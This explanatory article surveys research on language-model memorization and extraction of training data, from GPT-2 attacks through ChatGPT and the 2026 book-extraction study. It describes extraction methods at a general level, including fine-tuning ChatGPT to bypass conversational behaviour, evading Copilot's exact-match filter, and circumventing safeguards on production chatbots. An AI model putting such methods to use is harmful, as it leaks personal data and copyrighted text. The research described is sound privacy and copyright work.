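# The Stanford–Yale study of book extraction from commercial language models and the memorization research behind it

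## What it means for a language model to memorize a text

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested whether four commercial language models would reproduce the text of published books (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. The researchers extracted long passages from all four, and four nearly complete books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including two still in copyright in the United States.

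Many people had believed that language models keep very little of the text they are trained on. AI companies facing copyright suits have similarly described their models in court as stores of statistical correlations. That description can be accurate even if a model can recite a novel, and the way a model writes helps explain why.

### Tokens, weights and prediction

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Fifty tokens come to about 37 English words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate step picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay written for lawyers, gives the example of a model trained on many fairy tales. After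 "once upon a", the model might give "time" a probability of 95 percent, and "midnight" a small probability if Poe's "The Raven" was also in the training data.

These probabilities come from the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them, and they start out random. During training, the model predicts text from an enormous collection, and each time a prediction is wrong, the training program adjusts the weights that contributed to the error. The finished model consists of these numbers and contains no folder of documents or index.

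Anthropic made this point in a filing that Cooper and Grimmelmann quote: the model stores parameters (another word for weights), "not the texts of the training data". Cooper and Grimmelmann accept this description of the mechanism but reject the conclusion. Defendants say that a model learns "patterns", and Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a pattern can be very general, such as the usual length of a cat's whiskers, or as narrow as the fact that "widely" comes before "regarded" in the first sentence of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A model that has learned enough narrow patterns can produce the book by picking one token after another in the ordinary way, because at each point its weights give the book's next word a high probability.

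Nobody can read a memorized novel by looking at a model's weights, just as nobody can hear a song by looking at the bytes of an MP3 file. The more important difference from a file is that a model has nothing like the directory that lists the files on a disk. Each weight contributes to many predictions, and no known method lists the texts a model has memorized, so a researcher has to suspect a particular text and test for it.

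The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning a compressed copy that has lost its detail. Cooper and Grimmelmann add that the blur is uneven, with some sharp patches in a mostly vague picture. A model is far too small to keep everything it was trained on. Text that occurs many times in the training data is more likely to survive intact, though researchers do not fully understand why some passages survive and others don't. Whether a model that keeps passages intact is a "copy" in the legal sense is a separate question, according to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026).

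### Memorization and extraction

Memorization is the encoding of a specific piece of training text in a model's weights. Extraction is getting the model to reproduce that text in its output. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls memorization a fact about the model and extraction a fact about the model's outputs. (This is the same A. Feder Cooper who co-wrote the January 2026 study and the essay with Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell.)

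The distinction between memorization and extraction matters to researchers because they can observe only extraction. Nobody can read memorized text directly from a model's weights, so researchers usually measure memorization by attempting extraction and counting the successes. A success is strong evidence of memorization, because a long, distinctive passage that the user did not supply could only have come from the weights. A failure is much weaker evidence that the text was not memorized, since a model may encode text that no one has managed to extract. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in the year 79, which are too fragile to unroll but contained writing even during the centuries when no one could read it.

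An extraction attempt can miss memorized text because the prompt includes too little of the original. A longer excerpt often produces a continuation that a shorter one does not. An attempt can also fail by chance, because the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. Cooper and Grimmelmann imagine a jukebox that plays the chosen record half the time and otherwise takes the coin and plays nothing, though the record is in the machine either way.

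Scoring is also usually strict. The common test requires an exact match over the whole stretch of text. In one example reproduced by Cooper and Grimmelmann, a model received the start of an entry about a sea snail called Pat's cone. It reproduced the next two sentences word for word but then wrote the heading "Description" where the original has "Distribution", so the attempt counted as a failure. For all these reasons, a careful extraction figure is best read as a minimum for how much the model has memorized.

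### Why the length of a match matters

A figure can be called a minimum only if the matches in it result from memorization, and a short match may well be a coincidence. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite the ten-token phrase "I mean, it was dark, but", which ChatGPT once produced and which also occurs in a set of training data. Any fluent writer of English might come up with that phrase, and so might a model that was never trained on it.

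Longer passages are different because of how the probabilities combine. The probability that a model writes a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of those before it:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a language model gives each correct token a probability of 50 percent, it will produce five correct tokens in a row about 3 percent of the time, and fifty in a row about once in a quadrillion attempts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, work out the case in which each token has a probability of 90 percent. A passage of 50 tokens then has a probability of about 0.5 percent, and one of 100 tokens about 0.003 percent. A model will regularly reproduce a long passage only if it gives the correct token a very high probability at almost every step. If the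 passage is unique to one book, the plausible explanation is that the model was trained on that passage.

For this reason, researchers conventionally require a match of at least 50 tokens as evidence of extraction. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes this length as the minimum that the field tends to accept. The exact number has no special significance, and Cooper and Grimmelmann concede that any line between memorization and other learning is somewhat arbitrary because the difference is one of degree. Researchers set the threshold high because they consider a false claim of memorization a worse error than a missed case.

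Researchers can check this reasoning with a negative control, which applies the same measurement to text that cannot have been in the model's training data. In their 2025 study, Cooper and Lemley's team did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and a novel published after the model's training data ended. The copyright notice and some popular quotations scored as memorized, as expected of text that appears in many other places. None of the other passages, out of about 62,000 in total, had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion, so a passage of this length seems very unlikely to score as memorized by coincidence.

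A long match does not show where the model got the text. The same team tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Four small areas of the book still registered as memorized. They included passages from the King James Bible and a quotation from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, which Coates quotes and which appear widely online. Phi 4 had very probably memorized the quotations from other sources, so the result was not evidence that it had trained on Coates's book.

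### When the text was already in the prompt

Even a long verbatim output is not evidence of memorization if the user put the text in the prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which they included in the prompt. They then did the same with a parody about spices and recipes, which they had written for the test and which was very unlikely to be in any training data. ChatGPT repeated both equally well. It may also have memorized the monologue, but the first trial gives no reason to think so, because copying from the prompt explains both results.

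A less obvious leak might be a prompt that summarizes a passage, with the characters' names, the events in order and a few of the author's own words. A capable model that expands the summary into prose will sometimes produce a short run of words that matches the original. Cooper considers this a plausible explanation for short matches but an effectively impossible one for an unbroken run of 200 words.

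Some critics would extend the point to extraction in general and say that a user who prompts cleverly enough is the real source of the output. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over its articles, the economist Tyler Cowen joked that the day's lead article is also on your toothpick, if you measure from exactly the right spot and translate the number into English. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the toothpick can yield any text, so all the information is in the instructions for measuring it, whereas a model yields only some texts. When a model receives the opening of an article and supplies the paragraphs that follow, those paragraphs were not in the prompt.

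### Base models, chatbots and safeguards

The simplest way to test for memorization is to give a model a piece of training text, called the prefix, and see whether it continues with the text that follows in the original, called the suffix. This works well on a base model, which continues any text it is given. Most people have only used chatbots, which developers make by training a base model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A chatbot given the first half of a paragraph will tend to reply to it instead of finishing it. This makes the standard test a poor way to detect memorization in chatbots, though Ahmed and colleagues stress that chatbots still memorize training data.

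Models also differ in who has the weights. Anyone can download, run and inspect an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama family, so a researcher can see the probability of every token and control how the next one is picked. A production model is a commercial model that a company offers to customers with safeguards, while keeping the weights private. Outside researchers can send it text and get text back, but generally can't see the probabilities. The company seldom says what was in the training data, and it can change or withdraw the model at any time. Open-weight models include both base models and chatbots. Much of the research on memorization has used open-weight base models, where the measurements are cleanest, but the four models in the January 2026 study were all production chatbots.

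Developers can filter requests before they reach the model, train the model to refuse certain requests, or filter its output to block certain text before the user sees it. Filters don't change the model's weights. Refusal training does, but it mainly changes how the model responds, and memorized text can remain in the weights. A blocked request is therefore weak evidence about what a model has memorized. In the January study, Ahmed and colleagues had to circumvent safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 before either model continued a book, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so without circumvention.

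### Average rates and particular books

Researchers have usually reported memorization as an average, the share of passages drawn at random from the training data that the model reproduces. This share is generally small, and defendants in copyright cases have cited such figures to call memorization a rare bug. Plaintiffs have cited the same kind of research to show that models memorize, although it seldom provides evidence about the plaintiffs' own works.

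Cooper and colleagues show that a model's average memorization rate can conceal large differences between books. They estimate that Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 0.6 percent of passages in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. If the books were all the same length, the model could reach that average by memorizing about 1,200 books completely and nothing of the others, or a couple of pages of each. The actual distribution is very uneven. When the team tested overlapping passages with 50-token suffixes from the beginning to the end of George Orwell's *1984*, it found that the model had memorized effectively all of the novel. From every model it tested, the team could extract less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who is a plaintiff in a suit against Meta.

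Copyright law generally deals with specific works, and an author may want to know whether a model has memorized a particular book. The only way to find out is to test that book on that model. It is also unsafe to infer an average from individual books. Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily, so their results can't be used to estimate a rate for books in general.

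## 2021 to 2024: training data extracted from GPT-2, then from ChatGPT

Research on extraction began as research on privacy. In 2020, researchers worried mainly about phone numbers and private messages, and they had to argue against a common belief that large language models did not memorize enough to be worth studying.

### GPT-2 and the argument from overfitting

The belief rested on the idea that a model which memorizes its training text will also overfit. A model overfits when it predicts its training text much better than new text of the same kind. Large language models barely overfit, because developers train them on so much text that a model goes through it only once or a few times. Attackers had extracted training data before, but only from small models trained under artificial conditions, or when they already knew which secret to look for. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in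 *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, quote the prevailing view that copying from any given work was "likely to be, at most, *de minimis*", a legal term for too little to matter.

They tested this view on GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. By the usual standard, GPT-2 did not overfit. Because the model and the web pages were public, extracting the text would do little harm. OpenAI had never released the dataset, so the researchers couldn't design their attack around its contents, even by accident.

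The researchers first had GPT-2 generate 600,000 texts of 256 tokens each, in three batches. In the first batch the model had no prompt, and the texts lacked variety. Several hundred were copies of one streaming site's user guidelines. For the second batch, the researchers made the model choose its first tokens more randomly. For the third, they prompted it with five to ten tokens from web pages, and this batch contained the most memorized text.

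Nobody could check 600,000 texts by hand, so the team had to rank them. Ranking them by the probability the model gave each text worked badly, even though memorized text should score high. Many of the top texts just repeated one phrase or counted from 1 to 100, and in the first batch only 9 of the 100 candidates chosen this way were memorized.

The better rankings compared GPT-2's probability with a second measure of how predictable the text was. One used zlib, a file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive text to almost nothing but hardly shrinks a web address full of random characters. If GPT-2 gives a high probability to text that compresses badly, it probably trained on that text. Other rankings used smaller versions of GPT-2 for the comparison, because they have less capacity to memorize. In the third batch, 67 of the 100 candidates chosen with the zlib ranking were memorized.

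The team took 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations of three batches and six rankings. One of four authors searched the web for an exact match to each candidate. OpenAI then compared all 1,800 with the original training data. The final count was 604 memorized examples, about a third of the candidates.

Most of the extracts were dull text such as news headlines, error logs and software licences. Sixteen contained contact details of private individuals, and the most sensitive gave one person's full name, address, email, phone and fax number. One extracted string of 87 random characters occurred only ten times in the training data, all in a single document. GPT-2 could still reproduce some text that had since disappeared from the web pages it came from. When the researchers used extracts as new prompts, they could often recover much more, including a source code file of 1,450 lines.

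Two smaller experiments foreshadowed later research. The first used a training document that contained many Reddit links, some repeated dozens or hundreds of times. GPT-2 reproduced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times, while a version with less than a tenth of the weights reproduced none of them without extra help. In the second, GPT-2 gave 25 correct digits of pi from a bare prompt and 799 from a slightly fuller one. The weights were the same both times, so the first result reflected the prompt more than what GPT-2 had memorized.

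These findings refuted the argument that a model that barely overfits does not memorize its training text. On average, GPT-2 predicts its training text only slightly better than other text, but it gives far higher probabilities to a small number of training passages. The team found 604 such passages in the 1,800 outputs it inspected, out of 600,000, and could not determine how many there were in total.

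### Removing duplicates

Carlini and colleagues recommended that developers remove repeated text from their training data more carefully. The makers of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, had already tried to do this by deleting repeated paragraphs, and the makers of RealNews, a news collection, had removed duplicate articles.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) showed that a great deal of duplicate text remained in training data after filtering. One garbled 61-word sentence about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times in C4. Other pages, such as automatically generated flight advertisements, differed only in a date or city name. News collections contained the same agency story from several sites, each with a slightly different opening.

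Lee's team wrote two programs to find such text. The first looks for any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. It sorts every position in the dataset alphabetically by the text that starts there, which puts identical runs next to each other. The second compares whole documents and removes those that are nearly the same. Using the first program, the team found that about 7 percent of the tokens in C4 and 19 percent of those in RealNews belonged to repeated runs.

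The team then trained three models of GPT-2's size, one on C4 as published and two on cleaned versions, and generated 100,000 texts with each, without a prompt. The table shows the share of tokens in these texts that were part of a copied run of at least 50 tokens.

| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| C4 as published | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| C4 without near-duplicate documents | 0.19% | 0.26% |
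| C4 without repeated 50-token runs | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplicating the training data cut copying by a factor of six to fourteen, depending on which figures one compares. The models trained on the deduplicated data also predicted new text at least as well overall, and a smaller dataset is cheaper to train on. Developers therefore had reasons to deduplicate even if they didn't care about memorization, and many adopted the practice. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a paper on an open model with 20 billion weights, only two of the larger models then publicly known had clearly been trained without deduplication. The developers of the rest had either used it or described their data too vaguely to tell.

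Deduplication did not end memorization, however. Models trained on the deduplicated data still copied more often when the prompt came from text that had duplicates in the original C4, which suggests that the programs had missed some duplicates. Lee and colleagues also warn that deduplication may delete the line crediting an author and leave the content, because such lines often occur in many documents.

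### Discoverable extraction

By early 2022 researchers knew that large models memorized some text and that repetition made it worse, but their estimates of the amount were very loose. The GPT-2 attack had to guess which outputs might be memorized and then search for them. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, worked in the other direction. They started from the training data and asked how much of it a model could complete. This became the standard prefix-and-suffix test, which researchers now call discoverable extraction. It has four steps:

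1. Take a passage from the training data and cut it 50 tokens before its end, so that the last 50 tokens are the suffix.
2. Give the model the prefix and have it write 50 tokens, always taking the token with the highest probability. This removes chance, because the same prefix then produces the same output every time.
3. Compare the output with the suffix. The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 tokens match.
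4. Repeat this for thousands of passages and report the share extracted.

The team applied the test to GPT-Neo, a family of four open-weight models with between 125 million and 6 billion weights. All were trained on the Pile, a public dataset of 825 gigabytes that includes books, web pages and source code. Fifty tokens of the Pile average about 25 words, compared with about 37 in ordinary English prose. Testing the whole dataset would have taken more than 30 years on a single processor, so the researchers drew samples. Because a purely random sample would have contained very little heavily repeated text, they drew a second sample for their main results, with equal numbers of passages at each level of repetition and at each length up to 500 tokens.

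Larger GPT-Neo models memorized more. Each tenfold increase in the number of weights raised the share of extracted passages by 19 percentage points. Larger models are also better at predicting text they never trained on, but that explains only a small part of the result. The researchers checked this by testing GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection, on the same passages. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of them, against 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and its successes were mostly number sequences and stock phrases. Larger versions of GPT-2 did not show the same growth.

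Extraction also rose steadily with repetition. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the Pile and very often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times. No number of copies was low enough to eliminate the risk. The team also tested the models that Lee's group had trained on C4. Removing repeated text had cut the extraction rate from 3.6 to 1.2 percent for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original dataset. It had not helped for those with more than about 100 copies, probably because no deduplication program catches every variant in a dataset of that size.

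The third factor was the length of the prefix. The researchers extracted 33 percent of the passages from the largest model when they supplied 50 tokens of context and 65 percent when they supplied 450. Carlini and colleagues argue that ordinary users will seldom trigger memorized text by accident if it takes a long, exact excerpt. They add that, for the same reason, an auditor who doesn't have the training data may test a model and wrongly conclude that it has memorized little.

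The random sample gives a better idea of how much of the Pile the models memorized than these percentages, which come from a sample that deliberately overrepresented repeated text. Given the first 950 tokens of a 1,000-token passage, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7 percent of passages and GPT-2 completed 2 percent. The researchers concluded that at least 1 percent of the Pile could be extracted from the largest GPT-Neo model but not from GPT-2. Because the Pile is so large, even 1 percent of it is far more text than anyone had previously shown to be extractable.

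The effect of size also holds only among models with the same training data. Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated dataset that overlapped with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion weights memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the data had been carefully prepared or because OPT had trained on different text.

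The test gives only a yes or no for each passage. Researchers later addressed this weakness with probabilistic extraction, which computes how likely the model is to produce the suffix.

### Why exact-match filters miss copies

Developers can still try to keep memorized text from reaching users. GitHub had done this with Copilot, its programming assistant, by offering an option to block suggestions that matched public code over roughly 150 characters. Such a filter seems to solve the problem, at least if the problem is defined as exact copying.

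In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues examined that assumption by building a much stricter filter. Since nobody outside GitHub and OpenAI could inspect Copilot's filter or training data, they used the GPT-Neo models and the data those were trained on, the Pile. If the next token would complete a run of ten tokens that occurs repeatedly in the Pile, their program makes the model choose another. The list of forbidden runs fits into 1.6 gigabytes, so a company could run such a filter in practice.

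The filter worked as intended, and the outputs became much less similar to the training text on average, but some remained close copies. This is partly because a text can avoid every forbidden run of ten tokens by differing from the original only about once in every ten. After the filter forces one substitution, nearly all of the preceding text still matches the original, and the model is still likely to continue with the original text. The result may differ only in an occasional punctuation mark or synonym, and a human reader would call it the same passage.

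The researchers also repeated the discoverable extraction test with a looser matching rule, based on a score from machine translation research that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. In the worst case, they found twice as many memorized passages with this rule as with the exact one. That figure is only a rough guide, because they chose the cut-off by looking at examples and concede that the rule can both overcount and undercount.

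Copilot's filter had the same weakness. Ippolito and colleagues got past it with small changes to their requests, and Copilot sometimes produced near-copies that passed the filter even when nobody was trying to evade it. A developer could widen the filter to catch near-copies, but it would then also block harmless text that resembles something in the training data, and there is no obvious threshold for separating the two.

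### ChatGPT and the proxy dataset

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year most people who used a language model were using a chatbot. Existing research on memorization covered base models almost exclusively. Developers hoped that training a model to hold a conversation and decline some requests would also stop it from reciting its training data, and the first measurements seemed to support this.

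Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) began *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* with a discrepancy between earlier findings. The attack on GPT-2 had recovered only about 600 examples, but discoverable extraction suggested that many models had memorized around 1 percent of their training data. Perhaps an attacker without the training data could not extract most of what a model had memorized. Or perhaps the attack had worked far better than researchers knew, because they could not check enough of its output with a search engine.

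To find out, the team ran a version of the old attack on nine models whose training data were public. Each model produced a billion tokens, and a computer checked all of them against the training data. Between 0.16 and 1.4 percent of the tokens belonged to copied runs of at least 50 tokens, and each model yielded hundreds of thousands to millions of different runs. The second explanation, that the old attack had been limited by how much output could be checked, was mostly right.

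The researchers chose the length of 50 tokens by comparing a training dataset with news articles written after the dataset was created. Apart from direct quotations, the longest sequence the two shared was 25 tokens. The researchers doubled that number to be safe.

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so the researchers could not check the model's output against it. Instead, they combined four of the largest public training datasets, including the Pile, into a nine-terabyte proxy dataset. Companies train their models largely on web text, and text that appears many times on the web is both easier for a model to memorize and more likely to be in any large collection. The researchers counted a distinctive run of 50 tokens from ChatGPT as memorized if it also occurred in the proxy dataset. They excluded lists of numbers, repeated spaces and other text that a model could produce without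 having memorized it.

This check rarely counts text as memorized when it isn't, but it misses any memorized text that the proxy dataset doesn't contain. To see how much it missed, the researchers manually searched the web for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs. They found 150 online, while the automatic check had identified only 70. The automatic count was a minimum, though part of the difference may be because the manual search also accepted near-verbatim matches.

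Under the old attack, ChatGPT appeared to reproduce almost no training data. Only 0.02 percent of 50 million output tokens belonged to copied passages, compared with 0.85 percent for a closely related OpenAI model that had not been trained for conversation. Like other chatbots, ChatGPT tended to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. When the team supplied the beginning of a memorized text about the BBC and asked for the rest, ChatGPT apologized and replied that the user had not provided complete information.

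The researchers then found a kind of request that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce text resembling its training data, some of it copied word for word. For $200 in usage fees, they extracted more than 10,000 different memorized examples. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters (roughly 650 words), and several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters. The examples included paragraphs from novels and complete poems, such as "The Raven". About 17 percent of a sample of 15,000 outputs contained memorized personal information such as email addresses or phone numbers.

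The researchers used these examples to check how well the standard test detects memorization. They had 1,000 long passages that ChatGPT had already produced, so they knew it had memorized them. They gave it the beginning of each passage and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens. ChatGPT completed 3.5 percent exactly, while the related model without conversational training completed 75 percent of the same passages.

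This is probably the paper's most useful result for understanding later work on books. Discoverable extraction had missed more than nine-tenths of what ChatGPT was known to have memorized. A company that ran only this standard test on its finished chatbot could have concluded that memorization was almost no concern. The other model's high score also suggests that both models memorized the passages while learning to predict text, and that later conversational training left the memorized text mostly in place.

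The total amount that ChatGPT had memorized is much less certain. Nasr and colleagues estimated statistically from the extracted examples that it was at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, but they consider that estimate very poor because they had so little data. They suggest that the true amount might be closer to a gigabyte of text. They based that figure on the assumption that ChatGPT would keep yielding new text at the same rate as a much smaller open model, and nobody has confirmed it.

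The team reported the problem to OpenAI on August 30, 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack was specific to one version of ChatGPT and did not work the same way on the other production models the researchers tried.

### Gemini, fine-tuning and news articles

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the study, appeared at a machine learning conference with experiments from late 2023 and early 2024. The count for ChatGPT rose to 27,171 examples, again for $200. The researchers also tried the first attack on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but after spending $113 they had extracted text from only 23 training documents. Gemini may have memorized less, or an attack discovered on ChatGPT may have suited it poorly, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

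OpenAI had by then blocked the original attack. The new version of the study added a second one. The researchers used OpenAI's own customization service to fine-tune ChatGPT, or train it further, so that it went back to continuing text instead of answering. In the test, the share of GPT-3.5's output tokens that belonged to runs of copied text rose from 0.08 percent before fine-tuning to up to 17 percent afterwards. For GPT-4, it rose from 0.6 to 11 percent. The researchers did not count any text they had supplied in the fine-tuning, so the copies had to come from OpenAI's earlier training.

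The researchers repeated the experiment on an open-weight chatbot, Meta's LLaMA 2, whose base model was available for comparison. The base model produced copied text at a rate of 4.1 percent, and the chatbot produced none. Fine-tuning raised the chatbot's rate to 1.4 percent. If the same holds for ChatGPT, even this attack extracted only part of what the model had memorized.

Fine-tuning let the researchers target a particular document, which the first attack had not. They could supply the document's opening and see whether the model continued it. Given excerpts from published books, GPT-3.5 reproduced at least the next 50 tokens for about 4 percent of them and at least the next 75 for about 2.5 percent. Nobody outside OpenAI knew which of the books had been in the training data, so these rates are a poor measure of how thoroughly the model had memorized the ones that were. A fine-tuned GPT-4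 also reproduced portions of several *New York Times* articles. By the time the paper appeared, the newspaper was suing OpenAI over the use of its work.

The result with the news articles shows that OpenAI's earlier training had left passages from them in the model's weights, but not that an ordinary customer could have read them in ChatGPT. Cooper, a co-author, points out that fine-tuning changed the model, so it was no longer the one most people used. Nasr and colleagues expected this second attack to be harder to block than the first, because a company would have to change its customization service substantially. Other researchers returned to fine-tuning in 2026 to try to extract whole books, with much more disputed results.

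At the end of 2024, the published extractions from production models were still fragments. The longest string from ChatGPT was about 4,000 characters, while a novel typically has several hundred thousand. The first attack gave researchers little control over which text they got, and the second let them choose the text but required them to alter the model. When Ahmed and colleagues began their experiments in mid-August 2025, it was unknown whether anyone could recover a particular long work from an unaltered production model.

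## 2025: how much of particular books open-weight models have memorized

A yes-or-no test on random samples of training data is poorly suited to measuring how much of one novel a model has memorized. Hayes and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no result with the probability that a model will reproduce a given passage, and Cooper and colleagues then computed that probability at thousands of points in each of 200 books.

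### A probability instead of a yes or no

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) addresses a flaw in the standard test. The test always takes the model's most probable token, so a single wrong token ends the attempt, even if the right one was almost as probable.

One example comes from Pythia 12B, a model with 12 billion weights that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile. Given the prefix, it reproduced the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the correct next token was its second choice. The test took the first choice, so the text diverged from the original and the passage counted as not extracted. If the correct token is inserted there, every remaining token is the model's first choice again. When the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model produces the whole suffix 16.2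 percent of the time. In another example, the model copied an encyclopedia entry on a Japanese handball player but put him in the 1984 Olympics instead of the 1988 Olympics. The correct version had a probability of 9 percent.

Probabilistic extraction measures this directly by computing P, the probability that the model continues a given prefix with the exact 50-token suffix. P is the product of the probabilities of the 50 suffix tokens. If each token has a probability of 90 percent, P is about 0.5 percent, which is still enormous for one particular run of 37 words, because the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The standard test can miss such a suffix. If one token has a probability of 1 percent and the other 49 have 99 percent each, P is about 0.6 percent, but the standard test will miss the suffix every time.

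Researchers can compute this probability without running the model thousands of times. Generating text takes a separate pass for each new token, because the model can't compute what follows a token until that token has been picked. Here the suffix is already known, so the researchers can feed in the whole passage and get the model's predictions at every position in one pass. The program looks up the probability the model gave each of the suffix's 50 tokens and multiplies them. (In practice it adds their logarithms, because computers handle very small products badly.) The original program went through the suffix one token at a time. Cooper and colleagues later used the single pass, which takes less time than generating even one answer.

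Both teams assumed a common sampling method that chooses each token from the 40 most probable candidates. If the correct token is ever missing from those 40, the whole suffix has a probability of zero.

If a model produces a suffix with probability P in one attempt, the chance that the suffix appears at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. For the suffix with a probability of 16.2 percent, that chance is roughly even after four attempts and about 92 percent after 14. Hayes and colleagues checked this arithmetic by having a Pythia model write 1,000 continuations of each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the computed ones.

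They then measured 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile. By the standard test, Pythia 2.8B had memorized 1.3 percent of them. With unlimited attempts, 9 percent could appear in its output. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.1 and 16 percent. The higher figures are loose upper limits, since they include passages that a user might see once in a million attempts. For someone who tries only a few times, the standard test can overstate the risk. It takes more than 17 attempts per passage before 1.3 percent of the passages have an even chance of appearing in Pythia 2.8B's output.

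The choice of test can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B appeared to have memorized more of the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B under the standard test, but less under the probabilistic test at every number of attempts.

A measure that counts improbable outputs might also count text the model has never seen. To check this, the team ran the same test on 10,000 spam emails from outside the training data. Even in 50,000 attempts, almost none of the emails had a 10 percent chance of appearing, so the probability per attempt was below about one in 500,000 for nearly all of them. This was a single control on a fairly small model, and Cooper's team later ran several hundred controls.

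### Choosing the books and models

Cooper and colleagues tested models on Books3 because several developers are known to have trained on it, so a failure to extract a book can't simply mean that the model never saw it. They also chose it because it contains the text as the models received it. This helps when a test requires an exact match, since editions differ in spelling and punctuation.

The latest version of the study, from 2026, covers 200 books and 14 models in more than 3,000 experiments. Earlier versions covered 36 and then 50 books. The team drew 100 of the 200 at random and chose the rest, starting with *The Great Gatsby* and books by authors who were suing Meta, then adding popular titles and a few academic works that team members liked. After noticing that one model had memorized some very popular books, the team added more bestsellers. The sample therefore probably has a higher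 proportion of heavily memorized books than Books3 as a whole, and it makes up only about 0.1 percent of that collection.

Ten of the models were trained on Books3. They were Pythia 12B and nine models from four generations of Meta's Llama family, with between 7 and 70 billion weights. Meta's report on the first Llama models lists Books3 as training data. Meta's use of Books3 for Llama 2 came out during the authors' lawsuit, and Meta's documents describe the same data practices for Llama 3 and 3.1.

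Nobody outside the companies knows whether three others, DeepSeek V1 67B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and Google's Gemma 2 27B, were trained on Books3. The last model was Phi 4, the control trained without whole copyrighted books. The paper treats all 14 as base models.

### Moving a window through a book

A random sample might contain two or three passages from any one book. Cooper's team wanted to cover every part of it, and used what it calls a "panning for gold" approach:

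1. Start at the beginning of the book and take 100 tokens. The first 50 are the prefix and the last 50 the suffix.
2. Compute the probability that the model continues the prefix with the exact suffix.
3. Move 10 characters forward, which is about two words, and repeat until the end of the book.

*The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so starting a passage every 10 characters gives about 27,000 passages. Each is usually 300 to 400 characters long and overlaps almost completely with its neighbours. The team overlapped them because developers cut books into pieces for training, and outsiders generally don't know where the cuts fell. A passage that starts at an awkward point may also score poorly, while one that starts a few words later scores well. The team tried steps of 1, 10, 50 and 100 characters, and found that a step of 10 missed little that a step of 1 would catch, with a tenth of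 the computation. All the window measurements together still took the equivalent of 394 days on one high-end processor.

For each book, the team computes a single figure it calls extraction coverage. This is the share of the book's text, counted in characters, that lies in at least one suffix whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. Prefixes don't count, because the researchers supplied them.

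Coverage is the share of a book that the model can produce in pieces of about 37 words, each after a prompt with the 50 tokens that come before it. It isn't the share that someone could print out, because copying a book this way would already require at least half of it for the prompts. The least probable pieces would also take about a thousand attempts each, with nothing to indicate which answer was the real text.

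### Why the threshold is 0.1 percent

The team counts a suffix as extracted if the model has at least a 0.1 percent chance of producing it, or about once in a thousand attempts. A 50-token suffix reaches this threshold if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least about 87 percent.

To justify this threshold, the team ran more than 300 negative controls. These included a test on Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, one of four books from 2025, which is newer than Llama 3.1's training data. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the novel's most probable passage was 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

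The team tested whether a long enough excerpt would lead any capable model to the author's next words, even if it had not seen the book. They lengthened the prefix in steps from 25 to 800 tokens. On Henry's novel, coverage stayed at zero apart from the copyright notice, even with 800 tokens.

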